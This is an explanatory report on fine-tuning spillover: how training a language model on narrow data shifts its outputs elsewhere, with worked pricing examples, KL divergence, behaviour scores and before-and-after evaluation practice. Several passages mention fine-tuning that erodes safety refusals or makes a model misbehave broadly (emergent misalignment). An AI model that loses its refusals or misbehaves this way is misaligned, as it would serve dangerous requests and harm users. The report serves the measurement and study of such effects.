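# Spillover loss: how fine-tuning on one distribution changes a model's performance on another

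## Fine-tuning and its effects outside the training data

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model after a first, much larger round of training. Developers use it to add a skill, correct a fact, set a tone or teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, often with a small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's outputs on those examples, and usually on other inputs too. This side effect is called spillover, and it can be good or bad.

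Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a language model on a made-up passage about hurricanes that ends by claiming vermilion is the colour people most often connect with joy. They put the passage into batches of eight texts, in place of one ordinary text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. Its new completion for polluted water was "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", where before training it had given other answers with high certainty. They repeated the procedure separately for 1,320 texts, ranging from plain true statements to scrambled words, and found the effect in the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama model families. In a PaLM-2 model, three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart, were enough to produce the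 effect. However, a colour word appeared much less in answers about countries or jobs than in answers about colours.

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on the false statement that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago reused 79 for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled. Fine-tuning on mundane or randomly jumbled facts produced significantly less of this effect.

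The measured side effect of an edit depends heavily on which inputs researchers test. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of where models store facts, found that a single factual edit left the model's average prediction error essentially unchanged in all 20 trials. Such an edit could still change the model's predictions about the colour of sand, for example, because few sentences in a general corpus call for that fact and a change in those few would barely affect the average.

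### What training changes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and large models have billions of them. Pre-training sets the parameters using a very large general corpus. For example, if the corpus contains "The capital of France is Paris", training raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Fine-tuning starts from the parameters that earlier training produced. In this report, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning run under study, and θ0 denotes its parameters. If a hospital fine-tunes a chat model, that chat model is the base model, although many papers use the term only for models that have only been pre-trained.

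The fine-tuning set, S, consists of the m examples used in the run. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with a given answer, such as "Which colour goes with joy?" and "Vermilion", and training raises the probability of that answer. LoRA, a common way to save memory, leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains only a low-rank addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers does not guarantee smaller side effects. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of 205 million parameters fine-tuned on mathematical text learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

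Loss measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The SFT loss sums these terms over the tokens of the given answer. Much of the theory of spillover instead uses squared loss, which is half the squared gap between output and target and is easier to analyse.

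The other terms are easiest to understand in a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose a removal firm prices jobs using a model with two parameters, a charge per box, initially 2, and a charge per flight of stairs, initially 1. Job A has one box and no stairs, so the model's price is 2. The firm decides job A should cost 3 and fine-tunes the model on that one example. The residual, output minus target, is −1, and the squared loss, half the square of the residual, is 0.5.

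*Expected loss* is the average loss over a distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs. If three quarters of inputs have a loss of 0.5 and the rest have a loss of 0, the expected loss is 0.375. The *evaluation distribution* is the one used to judge the side effects of fine-tuning, and it usually differs from the distribution the fine-tuning data came from.

The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter a little against its slope, and the learning rate η scales the step. For job A the gradient is (−1, 0), because a higher box charge would reduce the loss and the stair charge makes no difference. One step with η = 1 raises the box charge from 2 to 3.

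The *Jacobian* gives the rate at which each output changes as each parameter changes. For a linear model like this one, it is the list of boxes and flights.

| Job | Jacobian | Price before | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one box, no stairs (the fine-tuning example) | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| B: one box, one flight | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| C: no boxes, one flight | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Job B was not in the fine-tuning set, and its price rose by 1. Job C's price stayed put. The Jacobians account for both. When one gradient step on an example x′ with target y′ takes the parameters from θ0 to θ1, the output on another input x changes by

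f(x; θ1) − f(x; θ0) ≈ −η · J(x) J(x′)ᵀ · (f(x′; θ0) − y′)

The last factor is the residual on the training example. The middle factor is the inner product of the two Jacobians, an entry of the tangent kernel. It is 1 for jobs A and B and 0 for jobs A and C. The formula is exact in a linear model and holds approximately in a neural network for a small step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a version for language models, with one more factor for converting the network's raw scores into probabilities. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains that one example's influence on another depends on how similar the two are and how strong the updating force is. Similarity here means similarity for the model, which may not match a person's idea of similarity.

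Ren and Sutherland's demonstration uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on one image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" on other images of 4s and on similar-looking digits, especially 9s. Predictions for digits that look different hardly change. Over many rounds, steps on 4s and steps on 9s reinforce each other, and the network ends up giving "9" extra probability on images of 4s.

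A change in a model's output doesn't by itself show that performance has degraded. Degradation is a rise in expected loss or a fall in score on the evaluation distribution, so it depends on what the right answers are. If the firm had been undercharging for boxes all along, the new price of 4 for job B is right, and the fine-tuning did some good beyond its one example. If job A was a special case, 4 is an error, even though the change in output is the same.

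### Why one might expect a local edit to stay local

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta, Kumar and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) argues against relying on the intuition that a large model should learn a few new answers without side effects. The paper calls this intuition natural, especially when the parameters move only a little, and it has a reasonable basis. The model has billions of parameters and the fine-tuning set imposes perhaps a few dozen constraints, so an enormous number of parameter settings satisfy them, and some of those settings presumably leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged.

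Marek and colleagues found evidence that a model with spare capacity can learn new data without getting worse on old data. They pre-trained small language models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing predictions on text the model itself had generated. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. Another, pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had little spare capacity, so any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. The penalty also mattered, because in a related experiment with only a weak penalty, every model could reach the target loss on the new data, but forgetting was severe. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore cause forgetting even in a model with spare capacity.

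The removal firm shows how that can happen. Suppose its model has a third parameter, a surcharge for jobs without stairs, which starts at 0. Raising the surcharge to 1 would bring the price of job A to 3 without changing the prices of B and C. But the price of job A depends equally on the box charge and the surcharge, so a gradient descent step that corrects it raises both by 0.5. This moves the price of job B from 3 to 3.5, half the change that occurred without the extra parameter. Job B was not included in the loss, so nothing in the training favoured the edit that would have left job B's price unchanged.

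A neural network uses many of the same weights to answer questions about colours, hurricanes and tax law. This sharing is also why fine-tuning is useful. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model to give the correct price for one box would want it to give the correct price for two as well. A method that prevented every change outside the fine-tuning set would also prevent this kind of learning.

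Keeping the parameters close to θ0 does not reliably prevent spillover loss. Awasthi and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the model and the training, that some spillover is unavoidable even when the parameters move only a small distance. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) finds that runs moving the parameters by similar distances can lose quite different amounts of general ability. The direction of the movement matters as well as the distance. In the firm's model, changing the surcharge by 1 does not affect job B, but changing the box charge by 1 does.

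### Earlier work on the same problem

The oldest research concerns *forgetting*, which is degradation on something the model had already learned. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, trained a small neural network on the "ones" addition facts, the 17 sums that run from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, and then on the "twos". The network forgot the ones abruptly, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list, by contrast, forget the first list fairly gradually.

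Later work on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, analyzed this mathematically. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) defined forgetting as the squared change in predictions on the old task's test inputs. They found that, when the network behaves like a linear model, forgetting grows as the two tasks overlap more. This agrees with the example of jobs A and C, which share no parameter and don't affect each other. Their measure doesn't use labels, so a model that improved on the old task would also count as having forgotten, which is one reason to distinguish forgetting from spillover loss.

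Research on transfer covers the same cross-effects when they help, as when training on a second task improves a model on the first. Research on distribution shift examines how a model that does well on one kind of input performs on another. Measuring spillover instead requires comparing the model's performance on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a model that scores poorly on unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning may have scored just as poorly before.

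Model editing aims to correct or insert particular facts without retraining the model. Researchers in this field have long checked both whether an edit works and whether it leaves unrelated answers unchanged, a property called "locality". *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that successive edits to one part of a model always increase the norm of the edited matrix, which can eventually destabilise the whole model. Some of the interference comes from the editing procedure. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2026) attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation in this field to the practice of training on each edit to completion before starting the next, and reports that ordinary mixed batches work substantially better. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examine whether edits survive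 later fine-tuning.

The most serious concern is the loss of safety training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that fine-tuning on a harmless task such as maths tutoring can unpredictably weaken a model's safety guardrails, with no harmful examples in the data and no ill intent from the developer. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025) also describes safety training as brittle under further fine-tuning, even on benign data. The evaluation distribution in this case is a set of dangerous requests, which the developer of a maths tutor may never think to test.

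### The word "spillover"

The sense of "fine-tuning spillover" used for measuring changed outputs comes from Awasthi and colleagues, who apply the phrase to unanticipated global change caused by localised fine-tuning in any kind of model. They measure it by the change in predictions on a chosen evaluation distribution. This report drops "unanticipated" from the definition, because a side effect is still a side effect when someone has correctly forecast it.

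Other researchers use "spillover" for shifts in behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) push a model towards one trait, such as cooperation, and use the word for the resulting change in its score on another trait, as assigned by a second language model. Two of their four ways of pushing the model use only the prompt, so spillover in their sense does not require training. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts the prompts that show "code spillover", 76 of 115 for a Qwen model and 43 for a Gemma model. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) instead uses "behavioral coupling" for links between a behaviour that fine-tuning targets and another that appears unexpectedly, including cases where narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. *Edit Spillover as a Probe*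 (2026) uses "spillover" for changes that an image-editing model makes outside the region a user asked it to alter.

None of these figures directly measures how much a model's outputs change. A model can reword most of its answers while its honesty score stays the same, and a small shift in probabilities can turn a refusal into compliance.

### The order of work

Forecasting or auditing a fine-tuning run starts with choosing a quantity to measure and an evaluation distribution, because a run can look harmless on one choice and damaging on another. The second step is to measure that quantity in a trained model and compare it with the base model on the same inputs. Estimating the change before training is the third step, because the estimates have to be checked against measurements. Mathematical bounds then show how small or large the change can be, where their assumptions hold. Judging whether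 the change is harmful requires separate evidence, such as correct answers, benchmark scores or a judgement about behaviour. Choosing a training method to reduce the damage comes last, because a method that limits every change also limits the ones the developer wanted.

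## Choosing the quantity to measure

After correcting job A, the removal firm may want to know how far its other prices moved, whether they became less accurate, or whether any have a particular fault, such as being below cost. Each question requires measuring a different quantity.

### Spillover loss

Write θ̂ for the parameters after fine-tuning. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover loss as half the expected squared change in the model's outputs:

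Spill(θ̂; θ0) = ½ · E[ ‖f(X; θ̂) − f(X; θ0)‖² ]

E averages over inputs X from the evaluation distribution. The double bars give the size of the change in the model's output, and if the model has several outputs, their squared changes are added together. Suppose half of the firm's other jobs look like job B and half look like job C. The price of B changed by 1 and the price of C didn't change, so the spillover loss is ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.25. The loss would be 0 if all the other jobs looked like C.

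The formula contains no correct prices, so the firm can compute spillover loss from a log of old enquiries. The name is slightly misleading, since "loss" in machine learning nearly always means error against a target. After their main theorem, Awasthi and colleagues mistakenly describe spillover loss as the model's expected loss on the evaluation distribution. The theorem is a lower bound on changed outputs, and by itself it doesn't imply any rise in error.

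Spillover loss squares the change in each output, so one output that moves by 10 adds as much as a hundred outputs that move by 1. The same loss could come from either pattern.

For a language model, we must also choose whether "output" means the network's raw scores for the possible tokens or the probabilities it computes from them. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but produces a large spillover loss on raw scores. Spillover loss on probabilities, however, can understate an important change. If the chance of a dangerous answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the answer becomes a hundred times more likely, but the squared change is only about 0.0001.

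### Degradation

Degradation does need right answers:

Degradation = L(θ̂) − L(θ0), where L(θ) is the expected loss on the evaluation distribution

A negative value means the model improved. Ordinary text needs no separate labels, because the right answer is the token that actually follows. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses this to track forgetting, comparing a model's loss on pre-training text before and after fine-tuning.

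Papers that use benchmark scores differ in how they combine gains and drops. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, average the changes over a set of benchmarks but count every improvement as zero. A model that gains five points on one benchmark and drops five on another has a net change of 0 and a forgetting score of −2.5. This convention suits a study of forgetting, but a developer who wants to know whether the model is better overall would want the net change. Forgetting scores in one paper can't be compared with net changes in another.

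An unchanged score is weak evidence that fine-tuning left the model unchanged. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on 6,400 instruction examples and tested it on hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave a different answer from the base model on 32.8% of the questions. Accuracy can hide these changes because answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score.

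Compression, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely, provides a clearer count of how many answers can change while accuracy stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions, in which 17.17% went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right. According to the paper, exact ties are more likely to occur by chance in a test that small, but about a third of the answers still changed.

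Kalajdzievski scores the fine-tuned model against the base model's predictions instead of the true next token. He gives three reasons. The base model may have been poor at the task, leaving little to lose; gains on some questions can mask losses on others; and the true token may be one to which both models gave low probability. These are good reasons for measuring change, but the score doesn't measure degradation, since a fine-tuned model that corrects the base model's mistakes also scores worse.

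### How changed outputs become changed loss

With squared loss, an exact identity connects the two quantities. Squared loss here is E‖f(X; θ) − Y‖², where Y is the right answer. It omits the half used earlier for job A, as Awasthi and colleagues also do when they define loss over a distribution. The new error is the change in output plus the old error:

f(X; θ̂) − Y = [f(X; θ̂) − f(X; θ0)] + [f(X; θ0) − Y]

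Squaring both sides, averaging and subtracting the old loss leaves

L(θ̂) − L(θ0) = 2 · Spill(θ̂; θ0) + 2 · E[ (f(X; θ̂) − f(X; θ0)) · (f(X; θ0) − Y) ]

The spillover term is never negative, so any improvement must come from the other term. That term multiplies each change in output by the base model's error on the same input. It is negative when the outputs tend to move in the opposite direction to the errors, towards the right answers.

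If the base model outputs 2.0 on an input where the truth is 2.5, fine-tuning could raise or lower the output by 0.3.

| New output | Spillover loss | Twice the spillover loss | Error term | Squared loss before | Squared loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.045 | 0.09 | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1.7 | 0.045 | 0.09 | +0.30 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The two rows have the same spillover loss, but one model has nearly eliminated its error and the other has more than doubled its squared loss. Any new output between 2.0 and 3.0 would have been an improvement. An output of exactly 3.0 would have left the squared loss unchanged but had eleven times the spillover loss of either row.

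The error term disappears when the base model already predicts the *conditional mean*, the average right answer among all cases with the same input. Suppose the firm's records describe two kinds of job identically, but half the jobs cost 1.5 and half cost 2.5. The base model quotes 2.0 for all of them, with a squared loss of 0.25 on each. If fine-tuning moves the quote to 2.3, the squared loss falls to 0.04 on the expensive jobs and rises to 0.64 on the cheap ones. The average is 0.34, a rise of 0.09, which is exactly twice the spillover loss. A quote of 1.7 gives the same average. Any change to the quote raises the average loss because the base model, though wrong about every job, has no systematic error to correct.

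For any one input, the change in output is a fixed number and the base model's error averages to zero over the cases with that input, so their product also averages to zero. This holds only for examples outside the fine-tuning set. On the fine-tuning examples, the change depends on the targets used for scoring, so a model can appear to improve just by memorising their noise.

A base model with systematic errors can give the same result by coincidence if the changes are unrelated to the errors. On an evaluation set split evenly between the two rows of the table, the average rise is 0.09, again twice the spillover loss.

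### KL divergence and its direction

The usual loss for language models, averaged over tokens, is called cross-entropy. Call the true distribution of the next token q, the base model's distribution p0 and the fine-tuned model's p̂. Then

Rise in cross-entropy = Σ q(y) · log[ p0(y) / p̂(y) ]

where the sum runs over possible tokens y. If the truth equals the base model's own distribution, p0 replaces q and the rise becomes

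Σ p0(y) · log[ p0(y) / p̂(y) ] = KL(p0 ‖ p̂)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so a base model that is exactly right can only get worse, as in the conditional-mean case. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the same formula for whole texts, summing over every possible string.

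No base model matches human writing exactly, but the condition does hold for text sampled from the base model itself. We can therefore estimate KL(base‖fine-tuned) by sampling text from the base model, scoring it under both models, and averaging the difference in log-probability. Amini and colleagues explain that sampling is necessary because there are infinitely many strings and we shouldn't expect an efficient exact method for neural models. The simple sampling estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL is never negative.

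KL divergence depends on the order of the two models because it averages over the first model's outputs. KL(base‖fine-tuned) weights each answer by its probability under the base model, while KL(fine-tuned‖base) uses its probability under the fine-tuned model. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, and fine-tuning changes the probability of the less likely one.

| Chance of the less common answer | KL(base‖fine-tuned) | KL(fine-tuned‖base) |
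|---|---|---|
| 10% before, 0.01% after | 0.596 nats | 0.105 nats |
| 0.01% before, 10% after | 0.105 nats | 0.596 nats |

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. In the upper row, the model almost never gives an answer it used to give, and KL(base‖fine-tuned) is larger. In the lower row, it now gives an answer it almost never gave before, and KL(fine-tuned‖base) is larger. KL(base‖fine-tuned) is therefore better suited to detecting lost skills, and KL(fine-tuned‖base) to detecting new misconduct.

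The upper row also shows how an estimate can mislead. Ten samples from the base model have a 35% chance of missing the less common answer, and the estimate is then −0.105 instead of the true value, 0.596.

Each direction of the KL divergence is the size of a change in cross-entropy loss under a different assumption about the true distribution. If the base model matches the true distribution, fine-tuning raises the loss by KL(base‖fine-tuned). If the fine-tuned model matches it, fine-tuning lowers the loss by KL(fine-tuned‖base). If neither does, the loss changes by KL(truth‖fine-tuned) minus KL(truth‖base), which can be positive or negative.

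The direction of KL hardly matters when fine-tuning shifts the raw scores only slightly, because both divergences are then close to half the variance of those shifts, weighted by the base model's probabilities. KL is therefore similar to spillover loss, except that it ignores a shift common to all the scores and gives little weight to tokens the base model would almost never produce. For large changes, the two directions can differ without limit. KL(base‖fine-tuned) is infinite if the fine-tuned model gives zero probability to anything the base model might write. Some sampling settings set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, so the calculation should use the full probabilities from before this cutoff.

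Papers often call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", which causes a good deal of confusion. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls KL(base‖fine-tuned) forward and KL(fine-tuned‖base) reverse. Khan and colleagues use "forward" for KL(supervision‖model), the divergence that SFT reduces. Here "supervision" is the distribution that supplies the training answers, and the base model doesn't appear. Their formula for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, includes a penalty on KL(fine-tuned‖base). A "KL from the base model" logged during such a run is therefore usually not the rise in cross-entropy derived above.

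The direction of the KL divergence affects what a model learns when the divergence is used as a training objective. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher, normally by reducing KL(teacher‖student). Reversing the direction, with every other setting unchanged, lowered accuracy on questions about recent news from 38.00% to 11.00%, and on a tool-use task from 66.30% to 55.67%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the usual intuition that averaging over the target's outputs pushes the model to cover all of them, while averaging over the model's own outputs lets it settle on a few. These results are about choosing a training objective, and they don't favour either direction as a measure of what changed after training.

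The choice of prompts matters as much as the direction of the KL. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on prompts from the newly trained task and use it to predict forgetting on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the same relationship on one dataset, but often found the reverse on another. KL on the new task's prompts includes the change the developer asked for, so measuring spillover requires prompts from the evaluation distribution.

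### The change in a behaviour score

A behaviour score rates one property of a model's answers, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests or how strongly it flatters the user. The quantity of interest is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before. Choosing the scale on which to subtract them takes some thought.

To measure how a push towards trait A affects trait B, Hunter and colleagues first have the judge, a second language model, rate whether a response gives any evidence about trait B. They drop responses that rate below 50 out of 100. The judge then scores the rest from 0 to 100. For a model X, with s(X, p) the score on prompt p, they compute

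z_B(X) = (1/σ_B) · average over prompts of logit[ (s(X, p) + 0.5) / 101 ]

S(A→B) = z_B(model after the push towards A) − z_B(model before)

The logit of a fraction q is log[q/(1 − q)]. It stretches the ends of the scale, and the 0.5 and 101 keep scores of 0 and 100 from becoming infinite. A rise from 0 to 10 therefore counts almost eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. This is sensible for traits like spitefulness, where the first appearance matters more than a change of degree, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the judge's decisions near zero.

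Dividing by σ_B puts different traits on the same scale. σ_B is the standard deviation of the per-prompt logits across the original model and all the versions the researchers made from it by the same method. An S of 1 therefore means a shift of one standard deviation within that experiment. A laboratory with a different set of models would get a different σ_B, so it couldn't compare its values of S directly with these.

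Averaging hides some patterns. Over a hundred prompts, one response that goes from 0 to 100 adds about as much as a drift from 50 to 53 on all of them. Hunter and colleagues also flag traits for which more than half of the original scores are already at 5 or below, or at 95 or above, because such a trait has room to move in only one direction. The judge also introduces error. When they rescored 1,200 responses with a second judge, the rank correlation was 0.92 overall but only 0.69 for the trait with the worst agreement.

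*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale. It divides the rise in the share of responses that show a bad behaviour by the largest rise possible: (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the share before fine-tuning and r′ is the share after. A rise from 10% to 28% and a rise from 60% to 68% both come to 0.2 on this scale, but the first is 3.6 times as large as the second in logits. The two scales differ much more for rare behaviours. A rise from 0.1% to 1% comes to only 0.009 on this scale but is a large change in logits. Neither scale is correct in general, so it is safest to report the two raw rates alongside whichever one is used.

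A rate also depends on easily overlooked rules about thresholds and refusals. The researchers count a response as misaligned if its score falls below 30, so a drop from 31 to 29 raises the rate but a drop from 29 to 0 does not. They count refusals as good behaviour when measuring dangerous content, but exclude them when measuring hallucination because a refusal contains no claim to check. A model that refused everything would have a perfect record on dangerous content, so they report refusals separately. They also track coherence and general ability, because a model that has merely become incompetent can give answers that look malicious.

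### Matching the quantity to the purpose

A company that needs the fine-tuned model to behave as it did before, perhaps because other software depends on its replies, should measure how much the model's outputs have changed, without using labels. Spillover loss does this for numerical outputs, and KL(base‖fine-tuned) does it for text. Both should be computed on inputs like those the system receives in use. These measures count improvements against the model, which is appropriate here because software written for the old replies can fail on better ones. If the greater danger is new replies that the base model would rarely give, KL(fine-tuned‖base) is more sensitive to them.

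A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters probably doesn't mind if the model's answers about drug doses change, provided they are at least as accurate as before. To check this, the hospital needs a set of correct answers, the change in the model's loss or accuracy on them, and a count of the questions that went from right to wrong. Spillover loss is a poor substitute for these measurements unless the hospital has reason to think the base model had no systematic errors to correct.

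If the developer of a maths tutor worries that fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, they need to measure how often it refuses dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning. Average KL over ordinary maths questions could be tiny, and maths accuracy could rise, even as the refusals disappear. A developer with several worries needs several scores. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which of eight bad behaviours had increased, so a developer who watched only the overall rate could miss an increase in the behaviour they were worried about.

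## Measuring the change in a trained model

After choosing what to measure, a developer has to compare the base model with the fine-tuned one without mistaking noise or a faulty test for a side effect. Much of the preparation has to happen before training.

### The procedure

The developer should write down the evaluation distributions before seeing any results. Side effects vary widely between abilities and model families, so someone who picked the tests afterwards could use true figures to support almost any conclusion. *CapTrack* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on legal material and found only minor losses in understanding a given text, but a fall of up to 29.4% in multilingual ability in the Llama family. The completeness of answers fell by 0.9% in Qwen models and 18.5% in Gemma models.

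Even two tests of the same risk can give opposite results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems. The fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers than the base model to the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, but more to those in BeaverTails-Intent.

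The evaluation should include the fine-tuning task and at least one distribution that the developer did not try to protect during training. If the developer mixes old maths questions into the fine-tuning set to preserve the model's maths, a good maths score is little evidence that the model has kept its French.

The next step is to run the base model on every evaluation input and store its answers, its token probabilities, the exact prompts and the sampling settings. A developer who keeps only the accuracy can't later find out which answers changed. A few thousand of the base model's answers to ordinary prompts are also worth storing, because one of the recovery tests described below uses them.

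After training, ideally with several checkpoints saved during the run, the developer reruns the same inputs with the same settings and compares the outputs item by item. Somebody should also read a sample of the outputs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to answer quiz questions with a single letter also gave single letters to dangerous requests. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. After a Qwen model was trained on one such quiz, its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%, apparently in part because of this misclassification.

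The last step is a control run on neutral data, with the same base model, number of steps, learning rate and format as the original run. Any further training can shift a model, and Hunter and colleagues saw drift after training on neutral data. A good control for a maths tutor might use the same prompts with the base model's own answers, so that the runs differ only in their answers. Awasthi and colleagues add a run trained on both distributions together, to check whether one model can fit both.

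### Net and gross change

Suppose the developer puts the same 1,000 questions to both models.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 260 |

Accuracy falls by a net 2 points, from 70% to 68%, but 100 of the 1,000 answers, or 10%, have changed between right and wrong. Of the 700 questions the base model got right, the fine-tuned model still gets 91.4% right.

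Comparing in pairs also makes the net change more precise. With b answers going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of n, its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which comes to 1.0 point here. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would give 2.1 points. Even with pairing, the evidence for a drop is borderline. If each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would still occur about 6% of the time.

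Real fine-tuning runs show the same pattern. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks, with 512 questions each. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, for a net gain of 0.05 percentage points.

Fine-tuning can also change answers mostly from right to wrong. According to *Synthesis by Design* (2025), it cut a Qwen model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 46.2% to 39.7%, and 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% went from wrong to right. The share of answers lost can never be smaller than the net drop in accuracy, whatever the cause. Yet the paper takes the fact that 9.1% exceeds the net drop of 6.5 points as support for its view that forgetting caused the drop.

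Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting losses and gains separately, because learning one fact, such as the name of an American president, doesn't make up for forgetting another. They used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 models before and after post-training, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in maths.

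Gross counts can also mislead, because guessing inflates them. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test because it reliably answers 73.3% of the questions correctly and chooses at random on the rest, getting a quarter of those right. If it makes new random choices on a second run, with no training in between, 5% of its answers will go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, which is the same 10% turnover as in the table.

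Harmon and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of answers that were right by luck before training multiplied by the share that were wrong afterwards. In this example the correction is 6.7% × 20%, or 1.3 points, but guessing accounts for all 5. The correction is too small because it assumes the guessed questions are no more likely than the others to be wrong the second time. Running the base model twice and counting how many answers change is a better check. However, if the model always gives its most probable answer, the two runs will agree, even though slight training could flip a near-tie. The control run is therefore the better comparison. If it also turned 50 answers from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, the fine-tuning data would explain little of the turnover in the table.

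### Mean loss and tail loss

Average loss hides changes in a similar way. Suppose 95 of 100 tokens each have a loss of 0.10 and the other five each have a loss of 2. After fine-tuning, the loss on the 95 falls to 0.05 and the loss on the five rises to 4. The mean rises from 0.195 to 0.248, although the model improved on 95% of the tokens.

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) observed this in a real model in *When Mean CE Fails* (CE stands for cross-entropy). They invented 120 facts about fictional places and people and wrote 30 question-and-answer phrasings of each. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20 of the phrasings and tested it on the other ten. For the first four or five passes through the data, every measure improved. Between then and the twelfth pass, the mean loss rose 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346. The median loss had fallen almost to zero, while the 95th percentile,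 which only the worst 5% of losses exceed, rose from 1.01 to 1.49. The share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%.

The worst losses came mainly from fill-in-the-blank phrasings, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats" followed by a blank. The model tended to put a question mark where the name should go, although it answered other phrasings of the same facts correctly. A developer who saw only the mean loss might have concluded that the model was forgetting the facts.

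The paper's title suggests the median as an alternative to the mean, and over the twelve passes the median correlated more strongly with the share of wrong answers (0.84, against 0.27 for the mean). But the median would have been a worse guide for choosing a checkpoint, because it was lowest after the twelfth pass, while the mean was lowest after the fourth, when accuracy was highest. Once the median is near zero, changes in the tail hardly affect it.

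In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues produced the split deliberately by training small story-writing models to match only a teacher model's five most probable next tokens. A model trained this way had a lower median loss than its teacher (0.525 against 0.609) but a much higher 95th percentile (7.82 against 5.57). A language model judge rated the two models' stories about equally, so the higher losses in the tail did no visible harm to ordinary stories.

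In both experiments, the test text resembled the training text, so neither measures spillover onto a different distribution, but the loss there can change shape in the same way. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and 95th percentile alongside the mean. For side effects, the tail often deserves the most attention, because a lost drug name or a rare but dangerous reply would appear there first.

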